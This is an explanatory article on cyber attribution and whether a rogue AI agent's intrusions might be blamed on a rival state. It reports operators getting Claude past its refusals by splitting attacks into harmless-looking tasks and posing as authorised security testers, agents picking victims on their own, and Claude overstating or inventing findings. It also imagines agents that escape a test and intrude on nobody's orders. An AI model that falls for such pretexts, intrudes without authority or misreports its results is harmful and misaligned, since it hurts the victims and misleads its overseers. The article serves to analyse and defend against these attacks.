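# Would a rogue AI's intrusions be mistaken for a rival state's?

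## How do investigators decide who was behind an intrusion?

In computer security, attribution means judging who carried out an intrusion and who is responsible for it. An intrusion is any unauthorised entry into a computer system, whether or not the intruder takes or damages anything. Governments want an attribution before they protest, impose sanctions, bring charges or retaliate, but they usually have to make it from incomplete evidence.

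In an invented case, technicians at a foreign ministry notice that an administrator's account has been opening diplomatic files at three in the morning, when the administrator was in bed. The intruder has copied some of the files, asked for nothing and left no message, and no group has claimed the break-in. The country is in a bad dispute with a neighbour whose intelligence service has capable hackers, and the minister wants to know by evening whether the neighbour did it. The intruder could be the neighbour, another state, a gang, an activist or an insider. It could now also be an AI agent (an AI model that has tools and acts over many steps without a person approving each one) that broke in although nobody told it to. Whether investigators would recognise such an intruder or blame the neighbour depends a good deal on how they work in ordinary cases.

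### Machine, person, responsible party

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, Herbert Lin writes that "who is responsible?" can have three different answers: a machine, the person who set the intrusion in motion, or the party ultimately to blame. In his example, someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which is controlled from another computer in Greece. The person using the computer in Greece is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service. The friend mentioned having problems with something at the San Francisco facility, but the two men never talked about hacking. There is some case for naming Greece, China, Russia or the crime group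 as responsible.

Investigators find the machines mostly through technical forensics, the search for traces on computers and networks. They get the internet address of the last computer in the chain from the victim's logs. They can then subpoena the internet provider to learn which customer had that address at the time, and with a warrant they can search that customer's computer for a link to the next one. They can lose the trail at any step, because providers may keep the relevant logs only briefly, anonymising networks such as Tor hide the route, and a computer abroad may be out of reach without the other country's help. Sometimes a government already has monitoring tools in an adversary's networks before an intrusion. Such tools reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea.

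Even a perfect trace to the Greek computer does not show that George was typing, because someone may have stolen his password. To identify the person, investigators need other kinds of evidence. In Lin's story, George had asked about the target's security on a hackers' forum eight days before the attack, and an American intelligence agency had been reading the forum. A nickname inside a malicious program may also appear on a dating profile. Typing rhythm can be distinctive enough to show that the same person carried out two intrusions, but investigators can use it to name that person only if they already have a sample of typing from someone they can name.

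The responsible party is the one on whose behalf George acted, and forensics may do little to identify it. Investigators rely on spies, intercepted messages, the history between the countries and who stood to gain. They also need to define responsibility. Lin borrows a scale from the policy scholar Jason Healey, on which a state may prohibit hacking but fail to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it, or do it itself. Where responsibility begins on that scale is a political decision that log data cannot settle. Lawyers use a narrower test. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), from a security policy centre in Geneva, treats legal attribution as separate from technical and political attribution, and as the only kind that counts towards finding that a state broke international law. Under the customary rule, as the NATO-accredited cyber defence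 centre CCDCOE states it, a private group's operation is attributed to a state if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

The security firm Mandiant's 2013 report on a group it named APT1 covers all three answers. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a named, usually state-linked hacking group that analysts track over years.) According to Lin, Mandiant traced large volumes of the traffic to address blocks belonging to Shanghai internet providers, and found that most of the remote sessions used a Simplified Chinese keyboard setting. It built profiles of several individuals from email addresses and website registrations, though it could not be sure of their real names. It then compared the group with Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, which had a similar mission and resources and was in the same neighbourhood. The victims' industries matched those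 that China regards as strategic. Mandiant asserted high confidence, but conceded that a different human group, some other secret organisation of Chinese speakers, might have been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

### What counts as evidence

In 2018 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issued a guide to cyber attribution. The Congressional Research Service summarises the method in *Cybersecurity* (2026). Investigators examine the intruder's tradecraft (habits, tools and precautions), any malware, and the infrastructure, chiefly the servers from which the intruder sent commands. They also consider intent, such as why anyone would pick this victim, and check outside sources such as security firms' reports and the press. They are then supposed to weigh competing theories.

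Most of these clues work by comparison with earlier cases. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) collects examples from published investigations. Hackers reuse servers because new ones cost money and take effort to set up, so a familiar server can connect a new intrusion to an old one. Researchers concluded with reasonable certainty that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and a spying tool named Duqu, because the two programs shared important parts and hardly anyone else had access to that code. Working hours can reveal a time zone. American prosecutors alleged that five Chinese officers had set their control system to go quiet at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends, Shanghai time. The software itself occasionally shows what the intruders were looking for. One espionage program contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".

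Some of this evidence is easy to fake. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that an intruder can arrange working hours and language settings as a false flag, meaning evidence planted to make the intrusion look like someone else's work. They also observe that the most convincing published evidence generally came from operators who made mistakes or didn't think about what traces their methods would leave. For example, the operator of Silk Road, an illegal drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a post containing his real email address. An intruder with no past or private life, such as a rogue AI, would not leave that sort of clue, although it may well make other mistakes.

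### Two ways of putting the clues together

The Diamond Model is a widely used scheme for organising what investigators know about an intrusion. It has four parts, which Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* lists as adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. At the ministry, the victim is the department that handles the disputed border. The infrastructure is a rented server in a third country. The capability is a stolen password and a small program that nobody has catalogued. The adversary is blank, and analysts try to fill it in from the other three. If the same server featured two years ago in an intrusion that they already assign to the neighbour's intelligence service, the neighbour moves up the list. (It should not move up very far, because someone else may have rented the server since.)

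Rid and Buchanan organise the work by type of question instead. Technical questions concern how the intruder got in and what it did there. At the ministry, the answer might be that a fraudulent email tricked the administrator into giving up a password, which technicians can establish with near certainty. Operational questions concern the kind of operation and the kind of attacker that could have mounted it. Investigators ask whether the intruder went straight to the border files or opened everything it could reach, how much preparation it needed, and whether the ministry is the only victim. Strategic questions concern who is responsible, why they did it and what the intrusion means for relations between the two countries. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical questions to the strategic ones, because the answers depend less on forensic traces and more on assumptions. More technical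 detail does not by itself remove this uncertainty, since the ministry could have a complete record of every command and still not know the motive.

An analyst can use the two schemes together, though Rid and Buchanan caution that the Diamond Model's mathematical formalism may suggest more precision than the evidence supports. They consider attribution partly an art that can't be reduced to a checklist. Neither scheme includes guidance on what to conclude if nobody is behind the intruder. The blank adversary corner of the Diamond Model can lead analysts to fill in a name, and Rid and Buchanan write that the ultimate goal is to identify an organisation or government.

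How well investigators answer the strategic questions depends largely on what other intelligence they can bring in. In the late 1990s, intruders stole data from the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions in a campaign that investigators named Moonlight Maze. The traces on the victims' computers were not enough to show who was behind it. Military analysts added intercepts and human sources, and checked past overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. They could then attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. This need for other intelligence is a main reason why Rid and Buchanan expect states with strong intelligence agencies to do better than even very good private firms.

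Investigators can also start at the strategic level, with political tension and a suspicion, and then look for technical evidence to support it. That is roughly what the minister is doing. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts may be inclined to reach the conclusion everyone expects. They imagine Saudi investigators who correctly identify a few local Shia activists as the attackers but wrongly assume that Iran gave the orders, although the evidence does not fully support it.

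The effort a government puts into attribution also depends on the damage. An intrusion that did no obvious harm may get only a partial investigation or none.

### How sure is sure?

Official attributions normally come with a level of confidence. The American intelligence community's general definitions, which Lin quotes, base these levels mostly on the quality of the information. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question permits a solid judgement, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not sufficiently corroborated. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or doubtful, or that analysts have concerns about its sources.

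The definitions the Congressional Research Service takes from the 2018 guide are slightly different. High confidence means investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the named party is responsible and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to a particular actor but has significant gaps. Private firms have their own versions. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts the official scale to the security company's own sources and ties high confidence to having few gaps in its intelligence.

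The phrase about viable alternatives matters a great deal for AI intrusions, because analysts can only rule out alternatives they have thought of. Suppose the ministry's team lists the neighbour, two other states and the usual gangs. It rules out the gangs because nobody asked for money, and the other states because they have no interest in the border. That leaves the neighbour, apparently with no viable alternative, so the team reports high confidence without having considered an AI that acted on nobody's orders.

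Lin notes that policymakers often have to respond with only low or moderate confidence about who was responsible, and that the confidence they need depends on what they intend to do. Early judgements are generally less reliable than later ones, so the answer the minister gets by evening will probably be among the least reliable her analysts produce.

### When the intruder is an AI

A rogue AI is an AI agent that carries out intrusions no person ordered or authorised, whether it escaped from a test or has no operator at all. Human-directed AI is an AI agent that carries out intrusions because a state, a gang or an individual told it to. The two could look exactly alike from inside the ministry's network, because the same model could be issuing the same commands in both cases. Lin mentioned in 2016 that the perpetrator might turn out to be a computer program running autonomously, but he meant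 a program that someone had set running for the purpose, which is human-directed AI.

To conclude that a rogue AI was in the ministry's system, investigators would need three separate findings:

- An AI did the work. The ministry's own logs may be enough to establish this. It clears nobody, though, because the neighbour and the gangs can run AI agents too.
- No one directed it to attack. The ministry's logs hardly bear on this. Investigators need to know what instructions the agent had and who, if anyone, gave them, and those records are wherever the agent was running.
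- Which system it was: which model, on whose computers and under whose account. Here the problem is the same as with George's keystrokes. A distinctive style identifies an AI only if someone has a labelled sample to compare it with.

Investigators can have any one of these findings without the others. They might be certain that an AI did the work but not know whose it was. If it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing its use, they might even identify the model and learn nothing about who gave it orders. In practice, they will often have to identify the system before they can establish that no one directed the attack, because until then they have nobody to ask for its instructions.

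That finding is also the hardest to accept from an interested party. Lin discusses a warship from an imaginary country, Elbonia, that fires a missile at an American ship. If Elbonia claims that the captain went rogue, Elbonia must demonstrate it, for instance by prosecuting him, letting the Americans interview the crew or handing over his orders and the ship's message traffic. The burden falls on Elbonia because states answer for their armed forces, and Lin considers it unclear how far such conventions apply to computer intrusions. The ministry's neighbour could be in a worse position. Suppose a rogue AI had been running on rented servers inside the neighbour's borders. The technicians would have correctly traced the traffic there, but the minister would be wrong to infer that the neighbour's government sent it. The neighbour would have no captain to put on trial, and perhaps no records to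 hand over. Even proof that nobody gave the order might not end the quarrel. It would defeat a legal claim based on the neighbour's instructions or control, but a minister who thinks that states should answer for whatever they tolerate on their territory could still blame the neighbour for failing to stop the AI.

Investigators can weigh a clue using two quantities. The prior is how probable an explanation seemed before anyone looked at the evidence in this case, and the border dispute gives the neighbour a high one. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence, so a clue that is equally probable under both explanations has a ratio of one and leaves the odds unchanged. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, gives the example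 of an operation that took place in Moscow business hours, from a Russian internet address, on a Cyrillic keyboard. Those clues make a hacker in Russia more likely than one in Brazil. But a gang in Russia would leave them as readily as an intelligence service would, so they barely help distinguish the two, and an impostor could plant all three. Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, as Lin says of separate radars that each faintly detect the same target, but only if the clues are independent, which they aren't if one impostor planted them all. At the ministry, the missing ransom demand counts against a gang, but it favours the neighbour over a rogue AI only if a rogue AI would have been more likely than the neighbour to ask for money.

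## What do state and criminal intrusions usually look like?

The ministry's analysts need to know how the usual intruders behave before they can decide how far a missing ransom demand or a login at three in the morning is evidence against anyone. People mostly break into networks to spy, prepare sabotage, make money or draw attention to a cause, and each purpose tends to leave its own traces. The traces are harder to interpret because states don't confine themselves to spying.

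### Spying

A state that spies on a network usually wants to keep its access. Its operators choose victims that hold something their government wants and avoid anything that would make the victim look for them.

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) linked a hacking group to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army and reported 141 victims in 20 industries from 2006 onwards. The group kept its access for an average of 356 days at the 91 victims where Mandiant could date its last activity. The longest stay was 1,764 days, or nearly five years. The operators came back periodically to take blueprints, test results, business plans, price lists and executives' email. They took 6.5 terabytes from one organisation in ten months.

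The choice of victims was also consistent with Unit 61398 being responsible. About 87% of the victims had their headquarters in countries where English is the native language, and the unit recruited people with good English. The victims' industries included four of the seven that China's five-year plan had named as strategic and emerging. This second match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mandiant itself thought that the group stole from an enormous range of industries without any system. A group that steals from 20 industries will probably hit several that China cares about.

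The best-known clue in the case, the group's working hours, came after the 2013 report, which did not analyze the time of day. In 2014, after American prosecutors had charged five officers of the unit, the security company FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, went back to its records of 1,905 logins to the group's intermediate servers. Security Affairs' *FireEye-Mandiant data confirms DOJ’s Findings on APT1* reports that 97.5% of the logins fell on weekdays in Chinese time, and 75% fell between 8 a.m. and noon or between 2 and 6 p.m. The prosecutors had found the same pattern in separate records covering five years. FireEye concluded that the group either kept Chinese office hours or was going to "painstaking lengths" to look as if it did.

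Another government could have faked the hours, but it would have had to do so for years in two kinds of record. The hours also don't show whether the intruders worked for the army unit or some other office in Shanghai. No single clue settled the attribution, and the hours only strengthened Mandiant's earlier case, which combined technical traces with a matching army unit.

The intruder at the ministry was opening files at three in the morning. If the neighbour is in the same time zone, its officers would normally have been asleep then. This is only slight evidence that the neighbour wasn't responsible, because hackers may work at night to avoid the administrator.

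These habits also change once someone publishes them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China*, Mandiant found that the groups it had exposed waited around 150 days before returning to their earlier level of activity and rearranged their servers to hide better. An analyst who compares a new intrusion with an old profile may therefore be relying on habits the group has dropped.

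Spies want to keep their access, and a message would prompt the victim to look for them, change the passwords and close the way in. Intrusions by foreign intelligence services therefore ordinarily come with no demand, claim of responsibility or other message, and analysts have no reason to treat silence alone as strange.

### How long intruders stay, and how victims find out

Dwell time is how long an intruder goes undetected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days across investigations covering 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and so get their access from the employer.

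Some intruders stay much longer. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden back door installed on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software, intruders stayed for an average of 393 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time such a victim starts investigating, it has usually lost the record of how the intruder got in, which was supposed to be one of the easier things to establish in an attribution.

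These figures cover only intrusions that someone discovered and Mandiant investigated, so the true figure for espionage could well be higher. They also don't show that spies have become quicker or clumsier since APT1, because the 356 days in that case measured how long the group kept its access, which can continue after the victim discovers the intrusion.

Mandiant also recorded how victims first learned of an intrusion:

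| How the victim first learned | All investigations, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| It found the evidence itself | 52% | 41% |
| Someone outside told it | 34% | 15% |
| The intruder told it | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money to release them, so victims often learn of the intrusion from the gang. But in 56% of the ransomware cases the victim heard first from its own staff or an outsider, and some of those victims presumably found the gang before it had sent any demand. Technicians at the ministry noticed the intruder themselves, so the lack of a ransom demand is weaker evidence against a gang than it would be if the intruder had finished its work and left.

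### Getting in and taking almost nothing

Some state intruders steal hardly anything. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (February 2024), an advisory by the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI, describes a Chinese state-sponsored group named Volt Typhoon. The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some of them small, in the United States and its territories, including Guam. It had kept a foothold in some networks for at least five years.

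Once the operators had working accounts, they did little except look around. They stole passwords again from time to time, apparently to make sure their access still worked. At one victim, they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. In one confirmed case, they had moved from the office network into a control system, a computer that runs physical equipment, and could have reached a second.

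The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States. The deciding evidence was that the group's behaviour didn't fit espionage. A water company has few secrets that a foreign government would wait five years to get, and the group wasn't collecting them. The agencies had a good basis for their conclusion, since they had seen the same behaviour at many victims over several years, but they were still inferring intent from access that the group had not yet used for disruption.

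Volt Typhoon also left investigators less evidence to compare. It mostly used the administrative tools already on its victims' computers, avoided leaving malware behind and deleted selected log entries. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside the victim's normal working hours, so as not to set off an alert. If so, its login times would partly reflect the victim's working hours and would be a poor guide to the operators' time zone. Operators this careful would probably not have opened the ministry's files while the administrator was asleep.

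Since Volt Typhoon, analysts can readily explain an intrusion with no visible purpose by assuming that the intruder is saving its access for later. If a rogue AI got into a water company, collected some passwords and then did nothing more, an American analyst would reasonably think of China. One such intrusion would be much weaker evidence than the agencies had on Volt Typhoon, but the analyst could find a state's involvement plausible without seeing anything stolen or hearing from anyone.

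### Making money

Criminals tend to be in more of a hurry than states. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) contrasts criminal groups, which aim for immediate impact, with espionage groups, which aim to stay as long as they can. Ransomware gangs now go after backups and the systems that control user accounts, because a victim who can't restore its files is under more pressure to pay. They often get their access from another group that specialises in breaking in. The median time between the first group's break-in and the second group's arrival fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so very fast intrusions can happen without any AI.

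A gang that wants a ransom has to contact its victim, and its message usually makes the intrusion much easier to attribute. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, shut its pipeline after an intrusion. The intruders demanded a ransom, the company paid 75 bitcoin (about $4.4 million at the time), and within days the FBI named a criminal group, DarkSide, as responsible. Judging by the target alone, a state preparing for conflict would have been a reasonable suspect.

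Thieves who can take money directly don't need to write to anyone. In February 2025 someone intercepted a transfer between two wallets at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and took about 401,000 Ether. Five days later the FBI named North Korea as the culprit in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The FBI published about fifty wallet addresses and asked exchanges to block them, but it did not explain how it knew who was responsible.

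Private researchers gave the public evidence, and did so sooner. The Record's *North Korea’s Lazarus hackers behind $1.4 billion crypto theft from Bybit* reports that the tracing firm TRM Labs attributed the theft to North Korea with high confidence because the thieves' addresses overlapped substantially with addresses from earlier North Korean thefts. Elliptic, another tracing firm, recognised the laundering method. The thieves had quickly swapped tokens that an issuer could freeze for Ether, which nobody can freeze, and then spread the money across 50 wallets. The firms' agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because they were reading the same public record of transactions and probably relied on some of the same earlier attributions.

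Without that history, the Bybit theft would have looked like the work of a highly skilled criminal gang. The target was a rich business, and the thieves moved hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes and made little effort to look like anyone else. Taylor Monahan, a security researcher at the wallet company MetaMask, told DL News that the malware, internet addresses and laundering all connected an earlier exchange theft to the same hackers, and added, "DPRK doesn't hide." So neither a financial motive nor a lack of caution rules out a state.

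Criminals are still more common intruders than spies. Of the groups of related activity that Mandiant observed in 2025, 41% were after money and 16% were spying, compared with 55% and 8% a year earlier. That leaves 43% of the 2025 groups in neither category, so it is fairly common for an analyst to be unable to say what an intruder wants. These figures are only a starting point for the ministry, because a foreign ministry in the middle of a border dispute attracts more spies than the average company does.

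### Being noticed

Hacktivists break into computers to make a political point, so they need an audience. In February 2011 members of the Anonymous movement broke into HBGary Federal, an American security firm whose chief executive had claimed that he could identify some of them. They put a message on the company's website and published tens of thousands of its emails. Because Anonymous announced the intrusion, nobody needed much forensic work to attribute it.

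Activist announcements are easy to fake. The group that attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 called itself the Guardians of Peace, but the United States attributed the attack to North Korea. Such an announcement therefore shows that someone wanted the victim to blame activists, usually because activists carried out the attack.

### Where the types run together

In June 2017 a destructive program that researchers named NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting package to companies around the world. It scrambled the contents of victims' computers and demanded $300 in bitcoin to restore them. Victims who paid got nothing, because the attackers had no way to work out the victims' keys. The program displayed an identification code that was supposed to let them do so, but the code was random. This strongly suggested that the attackers had never intended to run a ransom business. In February 2018 the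 British and American governments attributed the attack to the Russian military. A ransom demand is ordinarily one of the best signs of a criminal gang, but in this case a state used it as part of a disguise.

The Chinese company i-Soon blurs the categories differently, because it was a real business. Internal documents that appeared online in February 2024 exposed it as a contractor that hacked for the Chinese state. American prosecutors later charged eight of its employees and two police officers. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Wu Haibo* (2024) alleges that the company had over 100 employees at times and worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries. It allegedly charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more to analyze the contents. It also allegedly advertised a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal",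 a stock of flaws still unknown to the software's makers. No court has tested these allegations, and a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington suggested to the Associated Press that they were a "smear", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Sometimes a ministry told i-Soon whom to hack, and sometimes the company hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. On the scale of state responsibility that Lin borrows from Healey, the state could be directing the employees one month and only encouraging them the next, and a victim could not tell the difference. Some of the work would not have looked like espionage. In December 2016, at a police officer's direction, employees flooded the website of a New York newspaper critical of the Communist Party and briefly knocked it offline. To the newspaper, the attack could easily have looked like the work of patriotic activists.

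Analysts had been following i-Soon for some time without treating it as a company. According to The Record, the FBI connects it with a group that researchers tracked under names such as Aquatic Panda and RedHotel. So an APT name may refer to a commercial firm, even though it sounds like the name of a government unit.

Contractors also weaken the rule that a state's victims match its interests. The Justice Department (2025) describes a network of Chinese firms and freelancers who looked for vulnerable computers first and worked out afterwards whether the government would want the data. Often it didn't, and the hackers sold the data to someone else. Prosecutors charged two men outside i-Soon, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, with hacking technology companies, law firms, universities, local governments and health systems for profit, and only some of their customers had ties to the Chinese state.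 Yet prosecutors also link Yin to the late-2024 intrusion at the US Treasury, because an account he and his associates had set up controlled the servers used in it. A university that found the pair in its network would often have held nothing a foreign government wanted.

State tradecraft therefore covers a wide range of behaviour. People working for states have stayed hidden in a network for five years, and have taken about $1.5 billion from an exchange at once. They have stolen things their government didn't want as well as exactly what it needed. Some states have also begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which widens the range further. An unfamiliar intruder's behaviour can fall within this range even if the intruder isn't imitating anyone.

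A general resemblance to state intrusions should be rather weak evidence that a state was responsible. If states do most of the things intruders do, most intrusions are "consistent with a state actor", including many that gangs carried out and perhaps some that nobody ordered. Analysts learn much more from a match with one organisation's record. Mandiant pointed to Unit 61398 because of where the logins came from and what that unit did, and TRM Labs pointed to North Korea because it recognised the wallets. Unless the ministry's analysts find something equally specific, their case against the neighbour consists of a motive and an intrusion that many others could have carried out.

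## How do states and criminals already use AI agents?

If the ministry's technicians find that the intruder sent several commands a second for hours, they can be fairly confident that a machine did the work. If the commands also adapted sensibly to the responses, the machine was probably an AI agent. That would not show whether someone had sent it. In the cases that companies have published since late 2025, operators left much of the work to their agents, and investigators mostly identified the operators from evidence outside the victims' networks.

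### The campaign Anthropic attributed to China

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names the operator GTG-1002 and describes it as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

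Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators entered a target, and software they had built split the job into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, the operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Copies of Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. At its busiest, the campaign carried out several operations a second.

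People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The 80–90% figure is therefore a share of the effort, and Anthropic doesn't explain exactly how it calculated it. The operator's few minutes matter more for responsibility than the AI's hours, because the operator gave the orders in those minutes.

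Those approvals could leave their own trace, because an agent can work through the night but the person who approves its next step probably sleeps. If an intruder regularly stopped just before breaking into a system and resumed at nine in the morning Shanghai time, analysts would have a weaker version of the office-hours clue from the APT1 case. Anthropic didn't publish the times of day when GTG-1002 was active, so outsiders can't check whether it left such a pattern.

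Claude also often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Mistakes like these may help investigators recognise an AI's work, but a rogue AI and a state's AI could both make them.

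Anthropic gives much less support for its claim about China. It calls the operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and has evidence that the operators handed access to other teams once the first intrusions had met their goals. A state-sponsored group could well work like that, but so could a contractor such as i-Soon working on its own initiative. Anthropic doesn't say that these observations are why it named China, and it gives no other reasons. It also didn't publish server addresses, account details or malware samples that other analysts could compare with earlier cases. The operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, so even published samples would have contained little distinctive code.

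Anthropic may have had good evidence that it kept private, but outsiders can't check its claim about a state against public records like the transactions in the Bybit case. Its claim that an AI did most of the work is better supported, because Anthropic ran the model and could see its activity directly.

AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* reports that many people have also questioned why a Chinese group would use an American company's model and increase its risk of detection. The question is fair, since Anthropic did catch the group, but it is only a modest reason to doubt the attribution. The operators may have wanted the most capable agent they could get and expected their cover story to hold for long enough, and state hackers don't always try hard to hide.

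### The operator in Zhuhai

Operators can avoid American providers by using a Chinese model. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai, China, whose main agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The operator gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram.

In a session on 7 May, the agent looked for systems with a known flaw in one product and found 84 running it. It couldn't get in and decided the product wasn't worth more effort. It then compared how widely people used ten families of software and picked a different product, which had about 25,000 exposed systems in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. This attempt failed too, because the systems required a login. Unit 42 recovered no instruction from the operator after the initial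 task.

UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary by a university security centre, goes further and states that the operator sent one instruction and "walked away". A log with no later instructions doesn't prove this, though it may be true. Investigators trying to show that nobody directed a rogue AI will face the same problem. The case also shows that an agent can choose its own victims and still be human-directed AI, since someone set it to attack.

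The operator had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The operator attacked one target, a government body in Malaysia, repeatedly over several days, routing later attempts through intermediary computers to hide the origin of the traffic.

UT Austin RSOC also writes that the operator was "not a state program". Unit 42 is less definite. It calls the operator opportunistic and a self-described security researcher, mainly because of public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the operator maintained an automated feed of newly disclosed software flaws. The confirmed victims were in three countries and several sectors, and the agent attacked Chinese systems indiscriminately, which a Chinese intelligence service would have little reason to do. This is fairly good evidence against a state programme, though it leaves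 open whether the operator sometimes sold access to one, as other Chinese freelancers allegedly have.

The Malaysian victim would have found it much harder to reach that conclusion. Its own logs might have shown a persistent intruder who was interested in a government network and taking more trouble to hide, so the victim could reasonably have suspected a state. Unit 42 knew otherwise only because the agent made a mistake. In response to a Telegram command, the agent started a file server in the operator's home folder, which exposed the target lists, tool settings and session logs to the internet.

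### The same software for spies and thieves

Several groups have since used Cairn, an open-source framework that gives an AI model a goal and lets it choose and carry out one action after another. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports Unit 42's account of 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. The attackers broke into or took data from 10 of them, often after typing little more than a website's domain name and a one-line goal. Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team ran all 25 operations, and judges with moderate confidence that they were intelligence collection linked to China.

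The choice of targets is a good reason to suspect a state. Seven were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. One job also included network addresses and shared passwords, so someone had gathered intelligence on that victim beforehand.

Other parts of the campaign are harder to explain. The agents reached more than a million member records at an American teachers' union, which might have looked like the work of a data thief. At an industry standards body, the intruders overwrote a document in a live ballot, and a victim who saw only that might have suspected an attempt to rig the vote. The operator may have wanted both, or an agent with a one-line goal may have done things its operator had never thought about. Either way, the victim of an AI agent can infer less about the operator's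 purpose from the intrusion, because the agent made many of the choices.

Amazon investigated an attack with an even vaguer goal. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that the operator gave the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to "obtain shell access", which means getting control of the computers. The agents spent about 16 hours failing to get through one database server. They collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, research papers and similar sources, and spent over six hours trying more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. Then they found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program, and went from studying the program to writing files on the server within about 11 minutes. The operator stepped in for only one session.

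This odd mixture of skill and clumsiness would confuse an analyst used to human intruders. Previously unknown flaws are valuable, so their use suggests a skilled and well-funded group, but such a group would normally avoid thousands of failed logins that could alert the victim. Amazon nevertheless linked the university campaign to China, so the mixture doesn't show that an agent has no operator.

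Thieves use the same software. Gambit Security found that an operator using Cairn and two similar tools had compromised at least 27 companies and stolen more than 600,000 payment card records. NorForge, another security company, tied more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels to three groups that were after money. The largest group was Chinese-speaking and ran over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against American, Japanese and Australian targets. About one task in ten succeeded, and those took just under 23 hours on average.

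Finding signs of Cairn in a network, even with evidence of a Chinese-speaking operator, therefore does little to show whether the intruder is a spy or a card thief. The victim may be able to tell from what the intruder eventually takes, but if the defenders stop the agent on its first day, they may never find out.

Amazon based its attribution on an unprotected Cairn server, where it could read the operator's instructions, the project settings and the AI's output. Gambit Security also worked from the attacker's own server. These published cases probably make operators look easier to identify than they are, because they come largely from operators who left something exposed. A well-run intelligence service would presumably make that mistake less often.

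Even an operator's instructions to an AI can mislead investigators. The attackers in Unit 42's Cairn case told their models that every job was authorised security testing, and each operation produced a file stating that the client had approved it. GTG-1002 told Claude much the same thing. An AI that had escaped from a real security test could have almost identical instructions in its logs. Investigators who found such instructions would have to ask the supposed client or tester whether the test was real.

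### What Google has seen

Google's reports over 2026 suggest that hackers took up AI agents quickly. Early in the year, Google wrote that hackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agentic AI for malware and tool development. By November, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's analysts had seen several groups use open-source agent frameworks in live intrusions. Criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups were among those experimenting with such tools. One group linked to China was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

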